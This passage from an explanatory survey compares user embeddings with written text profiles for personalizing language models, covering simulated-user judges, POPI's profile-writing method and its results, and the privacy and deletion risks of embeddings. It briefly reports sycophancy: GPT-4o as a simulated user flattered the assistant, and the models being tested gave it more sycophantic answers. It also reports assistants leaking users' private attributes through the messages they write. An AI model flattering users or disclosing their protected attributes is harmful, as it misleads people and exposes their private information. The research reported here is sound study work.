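GPT-4o was much better at judging the models' overall strength. Strengths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with those estimated from people's rankings. But with only four models, a judge can achieve this by getting the large differences right. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked pooled training above personal embeddings, while people ranked personal embeddings higher. It was therefore least reliable on the comparison that matters most for user embeddings.

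The simulated users also favoured models listed first. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. Position made little difference to people's rankings. GPT-4o's messages were also less natural, averaging 2.3 on a 10-point scale, compared with 7.3 for people's. It flattered the assistant, repeated phrases from its profile and steered towards stock debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. In turn, the models being tested gave it more sycophantic and more opinionated answers than they gave people.

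GPT-4o is an old model, but newer work finds similar problems. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real messages to chatbots with a strong language model's versions of them. A judge scored the real messages 4.07 out of 5 for resembling a user's style, and the imitations 2.94. Showing a judge more about the individual helps only a little. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the model is given examples of one evaluator's judgements before predicting that person's next ones. This improved its predictions by an average of 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness, though some kinds of example helped more consistently than others.

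These findings weaken much of the earlier evidence for user embeddings. When GPT-4o played PRISM participants in the original tests of P-DPO, it preferred the personalized answers over ordinary DPO's 62% to 66% of the time, compared with the 51% implied by real people's rankings. The two experiments differ in other ways, and the earlier one counted ties as wins for both sides, but the gap is large. A simulated judge is more trustworthy when a simple written rule defines the user, such as wanting explanations for a child, because the judge can check answers against the rule.

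### Training a model to write the profile

The text profiles in PRISM-X came from a model that had never learned which descriptions are useful. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to read a few of a user's past choices and write a profile $s_u$. A second model, the generator, then answers with that profile in its prompt.

Training starts with the generator frozen. The writer produces eight profiles for a user, and each one earns a reward according to how well it helps the generator tell the user's preferred answer $y_1$ from the rejected answer $y_2$:

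$$R(s_u) = \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid s_u, x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid s_u, x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The fractions compare the generator's probabilities with and without the profile. A profile that changes nothing gives a difference of 0 and a reward of −0.69. If "prefers short answers, no formulas" raises the difference to 1 on one of Ana's choices, the reward is −0.31. If "values clear explanations" raises it only to 0.1, the reward is −0.64. GRPO then makes the writer more likely to produce profiles like "prefers short answers, no formulas". A second, optional stage trains the generator to use the profiles better.

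The writer learned to write shorter profiles, although the reward didn't include length. On ELIX, a dataset of explanations for readers at five levels of education, the average profile shrank from 536 tokens to 53. Brevity wasn't the reason for the writer's success, since the untrained writer did no better when told to keep its profiles about that short.

Chen and colleagues compared POPI with LoRe and PAL, two methods that learn an embedding for each user. In this comparison, they fed each embedding to the generator as a single soft token. All the methods used the same three-billion-parameter Llama model. The other two datasets were Review, where users differ in whether they like positive and concise reviews, and Roleplay, where each user has a detailed invented persona. GPT-4o received each user's true persona and judged whether the personalized answer or an unpersonalized one suited it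 better. The table shows how often the personalized answer won, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points.

| | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer, frozen generator | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI, frozen generator | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| LoRe | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| PAL, better of two versions | 51.7% | 78.7% | 33.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt, trained generator | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
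| POPI, trained generator | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

Profiles from an untrained writer model often gave worse results than no profile, much as in PRISM-X. Training the writer fixed this on all three datasets. When the generator was trained too, POPI clearly beat both embedding methods on ELIX and Review, but its lead over LoRe on Roleplay was within the margin of error.

The comparison puts embeddings at a disadvantage, because each user supplied only four or eight choices and the system stored them in a single vector. It also leaves out encoders such as Persona-Plug's. The users were simulated, so the results may not apply to real people. They do show that a written profile can hold at least as much useful information as a learned vector when a developer trains both.

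Written profiles can also lose information. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, a generator trained on users' original records correctly predicted 74.6% of choices in the most varied test, compared with 71.1% for POPI. The records took up about 1,400 tokens and POPI's profiles about 150.

### Profiles on other models

Any language model can read a text profile, so Chen and colleagues gave POPI's profiles to eight models that weren't used in training. Answers personalized with these profiles won an average of 71% of the time on ELIX and 80% on Review, but only 53% on Roleplay. With profiles by the untrained writer, the averages were 56% on ELIX and 54% on Review.

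The advantage was less clear with more capable models. On ELIX, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well with a user's past choices pasted into the prompt (72%) as with POPI's profile (70%), and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the past choices (79% to 71%). On Review, POPI was slightly ahead with both models. A capable model can apparently work out a simple preference from raw examples, so the profile's main benefit is its length of 53 tokens instead of about 3,200. On Roleplay, POPI's profiles made Claude's answers worse than unpersonalized ones, with a win rate of 38%, and the raw choices made them even worse, with a win rate of 14%.

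A profile stays portable only if the writer trains with a fixed generator. In a test with smaller models, the researchers alternated between training the writer and training the generator. The profiles grew to about 2,000 tokens, and when an ordinary copy of the generator used them, its answers won only 17% of the time. This training had presumably produced a way of using text that didn't work for other models. A profile written in words may therefore not be meaningful to another model, or to the user.

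Developers can also combine written profiles with user embeddings. In Spotify's podcast test, adding a soft token to a text profile slightly improved the predictions. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) is another attempt to combine the two.

### What an embedding can reveal

Users can correct a text profile because they can read it, and many will do so if asked. Although 92% of PRISM-X participants said their old statement still held, 47% edited it when they had the chance. But Chen and colleagues point out that a service that sends a readable profile to another company's model exposes the profile's contents to that company.

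An embedding is less safe than it looks, because software can extract information that people can't see in a list of numbers. Suppose a company holds embeddings for a million users, and 10,000 of them have stated their religion. It can train a classifier on those 10,000 and apply it to everyone else. Ana may never have mentioned her religion, but if her embedding is close to those of people who did, the classifier can make a good guess. This is possible because similar people get similar vectors, which is also what makes embeddings useful.

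*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier studies in which user embeddings from recommender systems leaked private attributes. Its own experiments were on the vectors that language models produce for items such as films. An attacker who obtained these vectors could often work out which items they represented, which could help identify users. Systems that build a user embedding from the vectors of items in the person's history may carry a similar risk.

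Someone might also be able to recover a person's writing from a vector made from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes earlier attacks that reconstruct a passage from a single embedding of it. A user embedding usually combines many passages, which should make exact recovery harder, and its size limits how much text it can hold. LatentPersonal's 16 numbers take up 32 bytes at two bytes each, which is too little for one long sentence but enough for a person's age, sex and religion. TAP-PER's 32,000 numbers take up 64 kilobytes, many times more than a written profile of a few hundred words.

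Private information can also leak through the answers. *InferPriv* (2026) tests assistants that know personal facts about a user and write routine messages on the user's behalf. Across five models, recipients could infer protected attributes from the messages an average of 16.8 percentage points more often than the messages stated them. Telling the assistant to protect the user's privacy helped, but even in a test where this eliminated direct disclosure, recipients could still infer the attribute in 21% to 25% of cases. Replacing the text about the user with an embedding wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the embedding is meant to make the answers depend on who the user is.

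### Deleting a user

If Ana asks a service to forget one fact, such as an illness she has recovered from, the service can easily delete it from a text profile, along with any records from which the system might write it again. An embedding doesn't store the fact in a separate place, so the service has to remove the relevant records from Ana's history and produce a new embedding from the rest. An encoder can compute the new embedding directly, but a table entry, as in P-DPO, has to be trained again.

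Recommender researchers have also developed methods for removing a chosen attribute, such as gender, from everyone's embeddings. *Encoded but Exposed* calls this attribute unlearning. These methods can make a classifier's guesses about that attribute less accurate, but they don't remove any particular person's data.

Deleting everything about Ana is harder if her data helped train the system. The service can erase her embedding immediately. But in PRISM-X, for example, each participant's choices also adjusted the ten shared embeddings and the language model's LoRA, and those changes remain after the participant's own embedding is deleted. The only sure way to remove them is to retrain the shared parts without that person's data. Text profiles have the same problem if a developer trains the writer or the generator on users' choices, as POPI does. If someone joins after training has finished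 and the service keeps the shared parts fixed, deleting their history and embedding, including any copies, removes everything.
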